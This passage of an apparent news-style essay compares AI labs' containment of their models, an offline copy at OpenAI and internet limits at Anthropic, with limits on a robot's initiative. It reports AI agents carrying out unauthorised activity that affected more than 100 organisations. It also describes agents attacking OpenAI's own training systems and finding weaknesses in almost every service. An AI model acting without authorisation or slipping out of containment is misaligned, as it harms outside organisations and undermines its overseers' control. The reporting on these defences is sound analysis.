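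Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such a step would be worthwhile for one company acting alone. According to InfoCom, he thought disconnecting the data centres would in practice mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI went ahead with its offline copy, and Anthropic had begun limiting internet access for its newest models two weeks earlier. Competition therefore didn't prevent either company from accepting some disadvantage. But OpenAI acted after serious incidents, and NDTV reports that the company had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A robot maker that has had no accidents may be less willing to slow down.

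The restriction also left the models' initiative largely intact. They still pursue goals and use tools, but their actions are supposed to stay inside the copy, which is more like fencing in a strong robot than making it wait for orders.

Limits on a robot's initiative are difficult to maintain. After the July breach, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that when the company had AI agents attack its own training systems, they found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". A robot's permission system could have similar gaps if it makes exceptions for software updates, remote support and other apps.

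A robot maker can copy OpenAI's approach by training its robots in simulated kitchens, where a spill harms nobody. But the robots have to work in real kitchens after they are sold, and OpenAI's restriction doesn't cover its own agents after they are released.
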